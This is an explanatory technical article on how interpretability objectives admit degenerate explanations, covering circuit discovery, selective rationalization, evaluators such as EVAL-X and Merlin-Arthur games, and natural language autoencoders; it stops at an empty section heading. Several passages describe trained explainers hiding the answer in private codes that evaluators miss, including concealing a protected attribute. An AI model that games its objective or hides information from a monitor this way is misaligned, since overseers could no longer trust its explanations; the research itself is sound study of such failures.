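# Degenerate explanations: how interpretability objectives are satisfied by trivial solutions, and what adversarial training changes

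## What interpretability objectives reward, and what makes an explanation degenerate

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. In many of its methods, a researcher defines a numerical score, called the interpretability objective, and a training or search procedure looks for the explanation that scores best. Most objectives combine how well the explanation reproduces the network's behaviour with how short or simple it is. Neither measures whether the explanation is true, and some explanations score well but reveal almost nothing about the network.

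### Parameters, activations, ablations and KL divergence

A neural network computes its output through a series of simple arithmetic steps. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed for every input. Most of them are in weight matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of values into the next. These intermediate lists are the activations, which change with the input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that is tiny by current standards but still has 67 million parameters. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model passes a list of 768 activations from layer to layer and outputs a probability for each of 50,277 possible next tokens.

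An ablation removes or weakens part of a network to see whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the part was probably unnecessary on that input. Setting an activation to zero may put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, so some researchers substitute the activation's average value. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses resample ablation, which replaces an activation with the value it took on a different input. Bushnaq and colleagues ablate pieces of the weights using a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that determines how much of each piece stays.

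To measure whether the output changed, researchers need a distance between two sets of probabilities. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Here $P$ is the original network's distribution over next tokens, and $Q$ is the distribution after the ablation, or the distribution the explanation gives. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the explanation gives them 0.5 each. The divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It is zero only when the two distributions match, and it is not symmetric, since swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the example gives 0.51. It is also the average extra length of a message when the sender draws symbols from $P$ but uses a code designed for $Q$.

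### A fit term and a penalty

One template covers most of these methods:

$$\min_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mu}\big[\ell(e,c)\big]+\beta\,C(e)\Big\}$$

Here $e$ is a candidate explanation from $\mathcal{E}$, the family of explanations the method allows. A challenge $c$ is one test of the explanation, such as an input, or an input with an ablation. The error $\ell(e,c)$ measures the mismatch between the network and the explanation on that test, often as a KL divergence, and $\mu$ is the distribution over tests. $C(e)$ is the explanation's complexity, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) writes the fit term this way, as an expected error over a chosen distribution of questions about the network. It encourages simplicity through the choice of $\mathcal{E}$ or a prior over $\mathcal{E}$, whereas many training methods add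 an explicit penalty.

In circuit discovery, the explanation is a circuit, a subset of the network's components that supposedly does a given task. The error measures the difference between the full network and the circuit with everything else ablated, and the complexity is the number of components kept. Bushnaq and colleagues instead write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, which are rank-one matrices (each the product of one column and one row). A second network predicts a causal importance for every subcomponent on every input, from 0 for "safe to ablate" to 1 for "necessary". Their fit term is the KL divergence after ablating unimportant subcomponents, and the main penalty is the sum of the importances.

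A natural language autoencoder fits the template less well. One model describes an activation in English, another rebuilds the activation from the description, and the fit term compares the rebuilt activation with the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this objective does not itself require the text to be readable or its meaning to relate to the activation. The descriptions stay in fluent English because of a warm start on ordinary summaries and a penalty during training.

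With only a reconstruction term and no penalty, the objective permits a degenerate explanation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which introduced the predecessor of Bushnaq and colleagues' method, notes that the importance predictor could then perform optimally by giving every subcomponent an importance of 1 on every input. The resulting explanation would be that the whole network is necessary for its output.

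### Four forms of degeneracy

That answer is a degenerate explanation: one that scores well on its objective while telling the reader little or nothing true about the model. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, use the phrase more narrowly, for explanations that encode a network's answer but have no connection with how the network reached it. An explanation that fits badly is a lesser worry, because the score exposes it. There are four main forms:

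- The empty code carries no information, and the model that should read it produces good outputs without it, as in the posterior collapse of variational autoencoders.
- The relabelled model declares the whole network to be a single part, and so reproduces everything while taking nothing apart.
- The lookup table stores a separate made-up part for each training example, built only to return the right output on that example.
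- The private code is a convention between the explainer and the model that reads its explanations, which carries the answer while the explanation's apparent meaning is false or irrelevant.

Each of these explanations can score well because the objective leaves something out. A relabelled model counts as a single part, and a penalty on the number of parts doesn't measure how much machinery that part contains. A lookup table can be enormous, but only one entry is active on any input, so a penalty on active parts barely affects it. An empty code incurs no penalty, and a private code incurs the same penalty as a genuine explanation of equal length.

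Researchers can often add the missing penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues note that without a simplicity requirement, they could call the whole target model "one big parameter component". They restrict each subcomponent to rank one and penalize how often it is active. Even so, some subcomponents appeared to perform two unrelated functions, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative. This kind of degeneracy is a matter of degree, since a decomposition can be mostly informative but still contain a few parts that combine separate mechanisms.

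### Three routes to collapse

Collapse means that training or selection ends at a degenerate explanation. It can happen in three ways, which require different repairs.

Sometimes the degenerate explanation has the best score. The clearest example is setting every causal importance to 1 under a pure reconstruction objective. Better optimisation doesn't help in such cases, because a perfect optimiser would find the degenerate explanation. Avoiding it requires changing the objective or the family of allowed explanations.

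In other cases the degenerate explanation ties with informative ones. A clear example comes from variational autoencoders (VAEs), generative models that compress data into a code and then decode it. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole et al., 2017) splits the training objective into a distortion $D$, the reconstruction error, and a rate $R$, the average KL divergence between the code for an input and a reference distribution that ignores the input. The standard objective minimises $D+R$. If the models are flexible enough, the best achievable distortion at rate $R$ is $H-R$, where $H$ is the entropy of the data, a constant. Each extra nat of rate then lowers the distortion by one nat, so the total stays at $H$. With $H=2$, an empty code scores $2+0$ and a code carrying half a nat scores $1.5+0.5$, so both total 2 nats.

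Alemi and colleagues built a small data set in which a good code should carry 0.5 nats. Standard training matched the data distribution almost perfectly with a rate of 0.0002 nats, so the code was empty. The same model, trained to hit a target rate of 0.5, matched the data equally well with a rate of 0.4999. Dozens of random restarts gave essentially the same results. Solutions that tie on the objective in theory therefore need not be equally likely in practice, and something in the standard training favoured the empty code every time.

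Interpretability objectives can also score plausible and implausible explanations almost equally. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment that started one autoencoder off on implausible claims. By the end of training, it explained 0.68 of the variation in the activations, compared with 0.70 for the standard version. With a gap of only 0.02, training favors the plausible text very weakly.

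The remaining possibility is that training stops at a degenerate explanation even though an informative one would score better. Search procedures usually make small changes and keep those that help, so they can halt where every small change hurts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example. Six parts receive two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the circuit combines their outputs by exclusive-or, under which two equal values cancel. The parts compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1\oplus x_2$, $x_1\oplus x_2$ and $0$, so the total is just $x_2$, and the first part alone is a complete and correct circuit. A search that starts from all six and deletes one part at a time can delete only the constant zero. After that, every single deletion breaks the output, so the search reports five parts, the first one and two cancelling pairs. This bloat is less serious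 than full degeneracy, but the mechanism is general. Two models in training can get stuck in a similar way. If early codes are mostly noise, the reader may learn to ignore them, and then training no longer rewards the writer for putting information in them. For this kind of failure, the objective may be fine, and it is the training procedure that needs to change.

### Average-case and worst-case scores

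The template above averages over challenges. The adversarial version replaces the average with the worst challenge that an opponent, in practice usually an optimisation procedure, can find in an allowed set $\mathcal{K}$:

$$\min_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\;\Big\{\max_{c\in\mathcal{K}}\,\ell(e,c)+\beta\,C(e)\Big\}$$

The two can rank explanations differently. The numbers below are invented. Explanations A and B are equally complex, the average weights the three challenges equally, and lower numbers are better.

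| Explanation | Challenge 1 | Challenge 2 | Challenge 3 | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole network as one part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A has the better average and B has the better worst case, but the average depends on $\mu$. If challenge 3 came up half the time, A's average would rise to 0.55 and B would have the better average, even without an adversary. The same is true whenever challenge 3 has more than four ninths of the weight. An adversary is most useful when nobody knows in advance which challenge deserves the extra weight, or when the weak spot moves as the explanation changes during training.

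No challenge hurts the relabelled model in the bottom row, so it wins under both scores unless the complexity term prevents it. The same holds in Bushnaq and colleagues' set-up, where the adversary may set a subcomponent's mask anywhere between its causal importance and 1. If every causal importance is 1, every mask must be 1, so the adversary can't change anything.

The gap between a circuit's average and worst-case error can be large. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three published circuits on a million pairs of inputs each, with one input to run and one to supply the replacement values. For the circuit that identifies which of two people receives an object, the mean KL divergence from the full model was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. The mean and maximum were 3.91 and 12.07 for a circuit that completes Python documentation, and 2.09 and 5.31 for one that picks a later year. The three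 circuits rank in the same order by mean and by maximum, so these data show that averages can hide failures but not that they can reverse a ranking.

The web version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports a case much closer to a reversal. On a prompt about a princess who lost her crown, the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Under random masks, a graph of six subcomponents gives it 0.969, which is higher than the full model's probability but still favors the right word. Under adversarial masks, the same graph gives it less than 0.0005. Pruning against adversarial masks from the start keeps 150 subcomponents. Someone scoring graphs on size and performance under random masks might favor the graph of six, even though it leaves out much of the computation.

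The maximum in the formula takes a lot of computation to find, and sampling or gradient search can only give a lower bound on it. Hadad and colleagues instead use formal verification, which proves a bound for every input in a continuous region. On four image data sets, only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits that passed a sampled test stayed faithful throughout the region. Certified circuits are guaranteed to stay faithful there, but they were 2 to 26 per cent larger than the sampling-based ones. They also took longer to find, about 50 minutes per circuit against a quarter of a second on one data set, and the networks tested were small.

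### The claim to test

The claim that interpretability objectives collapse unless an adversary is present is a strong empirical and mathematical claim, and it should not be used as a premise. It says that average-case training ends at degenerate explanations, and people who hold it usually expect adversarial training to prevent that. If VAEs are a fair comparison, the target-rate experiment counts against the claim about average-case training, because a constraint on the code was enough to keep it in use. The relabelled model counts against the expectation that adversarial training prevents degenerate explanations.

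*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes remedies that don't involve an adversary. Where too many explanations fit the data, it suggests a narrower family of explanations. Where a network contains several mechanisms that would each suffice, it suggests richer questions, typically more targeted interventions. It acknowledges that simplicity does not always single out one explanation. A fair test of the claim must therefore identify, for each method, which of the three routes leads to the collapse, and compare the adversary with the simplest non-adversarial remedy for that route.

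## Selected inputs that carry the answer in code

Selective rationalization is a way of building classifiers, mostly for text, that show the evidence behind each prediction. One network, the selector, picks a few words from the input, and a second network, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. The two networks can develop a very simple private code. Researchers have tried to remove such codes both with and without an adversary, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches.

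### A selector and a predictor trained together

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) call the selected words a rationale. A rationale must be short and lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. They assumed that short selections are interpretable, and jointly trained one network to select words and another to predict from them, so that the selected words would be sufficient for the prediction.

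In a typical set-up, the selector outputs a mask $m$ with a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it drops. The predictor receives only the masked text $R=m\odot X$, and both networks train to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p(Y\mid R)+\lambda_1\sum_i m_i+\lambda_2\sum_i |m_i-m_{i-1}|\Big]$$

The first term is the predictor's cross-entropy on the true label $Y$. The second penalizes each word kept, and the third penalizes each switch between kept and dropped words, which favors whole phrases. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes a version that sets a target share of words to keep instead of penalizing each one.

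The method guarantees that the predictor never receives the dropped words. But the selector receives the whole text, so its choice of words can depend on any part of it. As *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) points out, an unrestricted selector can itself classify the text and pass the result to the predictor through the words it chooses.

### The comma and the full stop

Suppose a data set contains 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and every review has at least one comma and one full stop. The selector infers the sentiment from the full text, then keeps only one comma if the review is positive and only one full stop if it is negative. The predictor learns this rule during training, so it classifies all 1,000 reviews correctly, with a cross-entropy of zero.

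A fresh reader is a model that learned to classify reviews independently of this selector. All 1,000 reviews contain a comma and 500 of them are positive, so a fresh reader given the same selections can't infer the label from a lone comma. It gives each label a probability of 0.5, is right half the time, and has a cross-entropy of $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats.

This is the route to collapse on which the degenerate explanation has the best score. A selection of informative words can easily score worse than the code. If the three most informative words of each review determine the label 95 per cent of the time, they fit less well than the comma and use three words instead of one. Even if they always determined the label, they would only match the comma's fit, and the comma would still score better because of the length penalty.

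Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe this code with the two marks swapped, as well as a version that needs no punctuation, in which the selector keeps the first word for one class and the last word for the other. When they trained Lei and colleagues' model on short descriptions of how beers look, it tended to select colour words. It reached 76.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.3 per cent for a classifier that read the full descriptions. They suspect a code in which some colours stand for "positive" and others for "negative". That is plausible but not conclusive, since reviewers may prefer dark beers to yellow ones.

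In a cleaner test, reported in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) added four meaningless tokens, A, B, C and D, to every film review in a data set. Their models could place attention (a set of weights over the words) only on these tokens and the first five words of the review. In the simpler of two models, token A received 68.0 per cent of the attention on positive reviews and 0.1 per cent on negative ones. On negative reviews, B, C and D together received over 93 per cent. All four tokens were in every review, so their presence carried no information, and the model was using its choice among them to signal the answer. The first five words of a review offer little evidence of whether it is positive, so the experiment shows that training produces such codes when they improve predictions, but not how often they arise elsewhere.

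### An adversary that reads the leftovers

One of the two changes Yu and colleagues made to the method was an introspective selector, which includes a pretrained classifier that reads the full text and predicts the label. The selector then chooses words using both the text and the predicted label. This improves accuracy, but it also makes it easier for the selector to encode the label in the words it chooses.

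The other change is an adversary, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. If the selection is only a comma, the rest of the review still reveals the sentiment and the complement predictor does well. Write $L_p$ for the predictor's cross-entropy on the selected words and $L_c$ for the complement predictor's cross-entropy on the rest. Each predictor minimizes its own loss, while the selector minimizes

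$$L_p+\lambda_g\max\{L_p-L_c+h,\,0\}+\lambda_s L_{\text{short}}+\lambda_k L_{\text{coherent}}$$

The last two terms penalize selections that are too long or too fragmented. The second term is zero only if $L_c$, the cross-entropy when predicting the label from the leftover words, exceeds $L_p$, the cross-entropy when predicting it from the selected words, by at least $h$. With $h=0.5$, the term equals 0.5 for the comma code, because $L_p$ and $L_c$ are both about 0. For a selector that keeps every word bearing on the sentiment, $L_p$ is about 0 but $L_c$ rises to 0.69, so the term is zero. Because the selector makes discrete choices, Yu and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, replacing the two cross-entropies with accuracies to keep the rewards bounded.

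Their equilibrium result concerns rationales that meet three conditions. The selected words must predict the label as well as the full text does, the remaining words must be less informative by the margin $h$, and the selection must be short and coherent. If the predictors are powerful enough, a selector that meets these conditions minimizes the loss above, because each condition minimizes at least one term of the loss. The theorem describes the optimum but doesn't show that training will reach it.

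The table gives results for the descriptions of beers' appearance. The two classes are balanced, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. A classifier given the full text scored 87.1 per cent.

| Selector | Complement adversary | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from leftover words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Original | Yes | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Introspective | No | 87.0% | 85.8% |
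| Introspective | Yes | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Without the adversary, the words that the introspective selector left out were almost as informative as the whole text, as one would expect if the selected words were a code for the answer. Adding the adversary removed much of this problem but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. On longer reviews, where the selector kept a tenth of the words, the adversary raised the share of selected words that people had also highlighted from 68.4 to 85.7 per cent. For the original selector, this share rose only from 86.1 to 86.5 per cent, so the adversary helped more when the selector had the answer as an input.

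Even with the adversary, the leftover words predicted the sentiment with about 73 per cent accuracy, far above guessing. Two human evaluators guessed the sentiment correctly from the leftover words 63.5 per cent of the time with the original model and 58.0 per cent with the introspective model and adversary.

### Interlocking

Training can also settle on a poor selection of words even when a better selection would score highest. Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call this interlocking. Suppose each text has two sentences and the first is more informative, but the selector happens to start by choosing the second. The predictor then trains only on second sentences and handles first sentences badly. Switching to the first would raise the loss, so the selector keeps choosing the second and the predictor becomes even more specialized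 in it.

They illustrate this with a small table of losses. The loss is 1 if both networks settle on the better sentence and 2 if both settle on the worse one. Starting from the worse sentence, the loss rises to 10 if only the selector switches and to 20 if only the predictor does, so neither network gains by switching alone.

Gradual change doesn't help either. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the selector chooses the better sentence. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in $\pi$. The selector's effective loss is the lowest of these lines at each point, and the minimum of a set of straight lines is always concave. With the two predictors in the example, it is

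$$\min\{\,\pi+20(1-\pi),\;\;10\pi+2(1-\pi)\,\}$$

This equals 2 at $\pi=0$, rises to about 7.3 at $\pi=2/3$, and falls to 1 at $\pi=1$. Gradient descent that starts near $\pi=0$ will therefore return to 0, even though the objective is correctly lower at $\pi=1$.

Their remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor rather than an adversary. This predictor receives every sentence, weighted by the selector's probabilities, so that none goes entirely unseen. The selector trains through the second predictor, and a further term keeps the two predictors' outputs close together. In one test, they pre-trained the ordinary predictor on first sentences, which almost never discuss a beer's aroma. After 20 rounds of this pre-training, the standard method chose the first sentence to explain aroma ratings in 80.5 per cent of reviews, and A2R did so in 41.5 per cent. For palate ratings, A2R did almost as badly as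 the standard method, choosing the first sentence 97 per cent of the time.

The 2021 paper also tests the complement adversary as a baseline, scoring each method by F1, which combines precision and recall against human highlights. For palate, the standard method scored 51.0, the complement adversary 50.3 and A2R 58.0. For aroma, the scores were 65.9, 66.7 and 70.0. The adversary helped somewhat on film reviews, scoring 28.0 against the standard method's 24.1, but A2R reached 34.9. These results suggest that penalizing information left in the unselected text does little to help when two networks keep each other from changing.

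### Readers trained on random masks

The comma code works only because the predictor learns from the selector's own choices. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) remove that dependence without an adversary. They study explainers that select the important features of an image or a table row and train jointly with a predictor. They prove that if the input determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best-scoring selector keeps at most one feature per example. So few features are enough because the mask itself can encode the label. Choosing one pixel from a 28-by-28 image allows 784 messages, or about 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits.

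L2X, an existing explainer that selects inputs, encoded the answer in its selections on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It selected one pixel per image, and its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0 per cent of the time.

To expose such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a fresh reader, EVAL-X, on random masks. Each feature stays or goes on the toss of a fair coin $r$, and the reader $q$ learns to maximize

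$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log q(y\mid x\text{ masked by }r)\big]$$

Because the coin tosses don't depend on the image, the pattern of the mask carries no information about the label, and the reader can learn only from the values that remain. In the review example, a surviving comma would be equally common in both classes.

A new reader has to be independent of the selector, so training one on the selector's output isn't enough. ROAR, an earlier test, retrains a model on inputs masked according to the explanation, and Jethani and colleagues point out that such a model can learn the code. In the review example, it would soon learn to associate commas with positive labels. The reader must also be independent for other kinds of explanation, including free text.

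REAL-X uses the same kind of reader during training. The reader learns only from random masks, and the selector learns to choose features that this reader can use, so no private convention can develop between them. BASE-X serves as a control, with the same optimisation procedure as REAL-X but a jointly trained predictor. The results on MNIST were:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
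|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls to roughly the level of guessing among ten digits. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative comparison because the two differ mainly in how the predictor is trained. Two radiologists also ranked explanations for 50 chest X-rays, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 out of 4. The next best method averaged 2.29.

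Random masks have drawbacks. With fair coin tosses, EVAL-X trains on masks that keep about half the pixels, so a single-pixel input is very different from its training data. Bai and colleagues similarly trained the reader on random masks, then froze it before training the selector. They measured how often the explained model made its original prediction from the selected features alone. On film reviews, random masks raised this rate from 48.8 to 97.1 per cent. On MNIST, they lowered it from 94.9 to 66.3 per cent, probably because a few random pixels reveal little about a digit and the reader has too many combinations to learn.

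Their alternative is to reweight the training examples by $P(y)/P(y\mid m)$, so that the mask $m$ no longer predicts the label. Suppose the two classes are equally common overall, but 90 per cent of the reviews that the mask reduces to a comma are positive. Among these reviews, the positive ones get a weight of $0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56, and the negative ones get $0.5/0.1=5$, so each class carries half the total weight. This method scored 99.8 per cent on MNIST and 94.3 per cent on the film reviews. It can't correct a code that always matches the label, because there are no exceptions to give more weight to.

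Explanations can also be built to exploit a fixed evaluator. Hsia and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built coded explanations using only the explained model's predicted labels. On film reviews, ten selected words gave 83.7 per cent accuracy under EVAL-X, too high for the cutoff to flag them as codes.

### What counts as a code

These tests lacked a general definition of the thing they were looking for, which Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply. Let $v$ be a set of features, $x_v$ their values, and $E_v$ an indicator equal to 1 when the selector chooses exactly that set. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

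$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v=a$$

In words, the selector's choice of features still helps predict the label once the features' values are known. The comma code meets this condition, as does a medical explainer that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not.

Puli and colleagues give a less blatant example of such a code, using three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$. When $c=1$ the label copies $a$ with probability 0.9, and when $c=0$ it copies $b$ with probability 0.9. A selector that shows $a$ in the first case and $b$ in the second always displays the relevant coin but hides $c$, which determines which coin is relevant. A reader who knows the selector's rule predicts the label correctly 90 per cent of the time, but one who sees only that $a=1$, without knowing why it was selected, should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7.

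EVAL-X does not reliably reject this selector. It gives the selector an average log-probability of $0.9\ln 0.7+0.1\ln 0.3$, or about −0.44, where higher is better. Always showing $c$, which encodes nothing, scores −0.69, and always showing $a$ scores −0.61. Showing $c$ together with the relevant coin also encodes nothing and scores −0.33, the best possible. Puli and colleagues prove in general that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score is never encoding, but that a size limit can make that score unattainable, in which case an encoding explanation may score highest. In this example, raising the limit from one coin to two fixes the problem.

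Tests that examine the unselected inputs do worse. ROAR and a related test, FRESH, give the coded selection a perfect score because the remaining coins carry no information about the label once the relevant one is removed. The complement predictor of Yu and colleagues sees the same remaining coins, so it should do no better than guessing, and its penalty would be zero for any margin $h$ up to about 0.37. Even a stronger adversary can miss the code if it examines only the unselected inputs.

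Puli and colleagues' test, STRIPE-X, measures how much information $E_v$ gives about the label beyond the displayed values. This extra information is the full 0.69 nats for the comma code and about 0.10 nats for the three coins. Puli and colleagues prove that STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They also used it to find encoding in a language model's explanations of film-review sentiment, even though the prompt had asked for explanations that did not encode.

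### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Another kind of adversary attacks the meaning of the selected features. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) borrows the idea from interactive proofs, in which a checker of limited power examines evidence from a prover it doesn't trust. Arthur is a classifier that receives a few features and may answer "Don't know!". Two selectors send it features. Merlin is trained to lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana to the wrong one. Arthur cannot tell which of them sent the features.

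Under the comma code, Morgana could take any negative review, send one of its commas, and get the answer "positive". Training would then push Arthur towards answering "Don't know!" to commas, so Merlin would gain nothing by sending them. The three-coin code has the same weakness. Morgana can send a coin with the wrong value in 55 per cent of cases, and Arthur cannot tell that it is irrelevant.

Two measurable quantities summarize the game. Completeness is how often Arthur is right with Merlin's features, and soundness is how often Morgana fails to produce a wrong answer. Let $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$ be upper limits on the failure rates for the two, taken over the worse of two classes. Wäldchen and colleagues use them to bound the average precision of Merlin's features. This is the probability that another randomly drawn input has the same class, given that it contains the same feature.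 Their bound is

$$\text{precision}\;\ge\;c-\frac{r}{c+r/B},\qquad\text{where } c=1-\epsilon_c \text{ and } r=\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}$$

Here $B$ measures how unequal the two classes are in size, and $\alpha$ measures how good Morgana is at finding features that Merlin can find. The asymmetric feature correlation $\kappa$ is large when a group of features is spread across many inputs in one class but concentrated in a few in the other.

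With $B=\alpha=\kappa=1$, the bound for the comma code is 0.5, exactly the precision of a comma, because Arthur is always right with Merlin ($\epsilon_c=0$) and always wrong with Morgana ($\epsilon_s=1$). If both failure rates are 5 per cent, the bound rises to 0.90, which for balanced classes guarantees an average of at least 0.53 bits of information about the label. With the same failure rates and $\kappa=6$, the bound drops to 0.71 and the guarantee to about 0.13 bits.

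So a lot depends on $\kappa$. In an example from the paper, one class contains six images that each show a different fish, and one image of six different fruits. The other class contains six images that each show a single fruit, and one image of all six fish. Merlin can send a fish to signal the first class and a fruit to signal the second. Yet each fish appears once in each class, so its precision is only 0.5. Morgana can exploit this only in the two images that show six objects, which make up one-seventh of the data, so the game looks nearly sound.

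Wäldchen and colleagues note that the complement predictor also fails on this example, because removing the only fish from an image leaves it nothing to use. They acknowledge that they cannot confirm whether a given data set has a small $\kappa$, but they conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to identify the features that make $\kappa$ large. In tests on pairs of MNIST digits, the bound never exceeded the measured precision, but it became very loose when Merlin could send only a few pixels. The theory covers only two classes and assumes that every input has one definite label.

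Their experiment on concealment is more persuasive. They trained a classifier on census records to accept only men, allowed Merlin to send one feature, and penalized Merlin for sending "sex". With no weight on soundness, Merlin signalled a person's sex by sending "education" for men and "working hours" for women. When they required high soundness, Merlin went back to sending "sex" despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide "sex", but accuracy fell to 45 per cent, so the classifier no longer discriminated successfully. They had removed marital status and relationship from the records beforehand. With those included, Merlin could use them to convey sex. Morgana could not prevent this because they really are correlated with sex, and the game removes only conventions invented during training.

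### Redundant evidence and newer objectives

Bai and colleagues object that complement training can favor redundant features. Suppose a review contains a strong clue $a$, a weaker clue $b$, and a near-copy of each, $a'$ and $b'$, and the selector may keep only two of the four. Choosing $a$ and $b$ would tell a reader the most, but it leaves both copies behind, so the complement predictor does as well as the predictor. Choosing $a$ and $a'$ leaves the complement predictor only the weaker clue and its copy, which widens the gap between the two predictors that the selector is rewarded for.

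They argue this by example and don't test it. In their own experiments, an adversarial method that rewards the same kind of gap performed best on three of four data sets, with 98.5 per cent accuracy on film reviews against 97.1 for random masks. However, that method had the advantage of using the explained model's gradients, and the accuracy measure doesn't account for redundancy. Redundancy also may not always be a fault. If a classifier relies on both $a$ and $a'$, an explanation that omits one of them is incomplete. The objection to redundancy is strongest when the limit on length is tight, because every copy then takes the place of a different clue.

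Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) question the prediction objective itself in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, mainly because of spurious features. A beer's taste, for example, can predict the rating of its appearance because good brands tend to do well on both. They replace the usual objective with the KL divergence between the label distribution given the full text and the distribution given the text without the rationale. Removing comments on taste changes little as long as the comments on appearance remain, so the new objective favours selecting taste no more than selecting noise. On six data sets, this improved the overlap with human highlights by up to 10.4 per cent over competing methods.

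The comma should also get no credit under such an objective, since removing one comma from a review barely changes what the rest implies. But the three-coin code would still score well, because the objective scores a selection by the inputs that remain once it is removed. Selecting $a$ and $a'$ would also score well, and better than selecting $a$ and $b$, since removing $a$ and $b$ leaves a copy of each and changes almost nothing.

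*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. If four-fifths of a selection is genuine evidence and the rest is noise, the predictor may already be nearly certain, so replacing the noise would barely improve the training objective. The paper proposes instead to maximize the norm (overall size) of the network's internal representation of the selected words, on the reasoning that inputs a network has learned to use produce larger representations than unfamiliar ones. On four text data sets and one graph data set, this method found better rationales than the standard objective and several improved versions of it. It may not prevent a code, however, because a network trained on coded selections would have learned to use commas, and a comma could then also produce a large representation.

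## Text explanations trained by reconstruction

A selector can signal only with words already in the input, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes its own English description of an activation. The NLA therefore has many more ways to form a private code, and like the selector, it trains alongside the model that reads its output. NLAs have still helped researchers find real faults in language models, so at least some of their explanations must be informative.

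### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the language model they want to explain. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The activation $h$ takes the place of one word in that prompt, and the verbalizer writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads the explanation and outputs an estimate $\hat h(z)$. With every activation scaled to length one, the pair trains to minimize

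$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2\big]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the squared error as its reward. For open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

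$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Training works badly when it starts from unmodified copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised warm start. They cut off passages at random points and ask Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be thinking about there. They then train both copies on these answers, which are guesses based on the text alone. The warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A KL penalty keeps the verbalizer's choice of words close to what it was after the warm start.

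In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while FVE went up. Training on the objective alone can therefore produce a code that people can't read.

### Copying the source text

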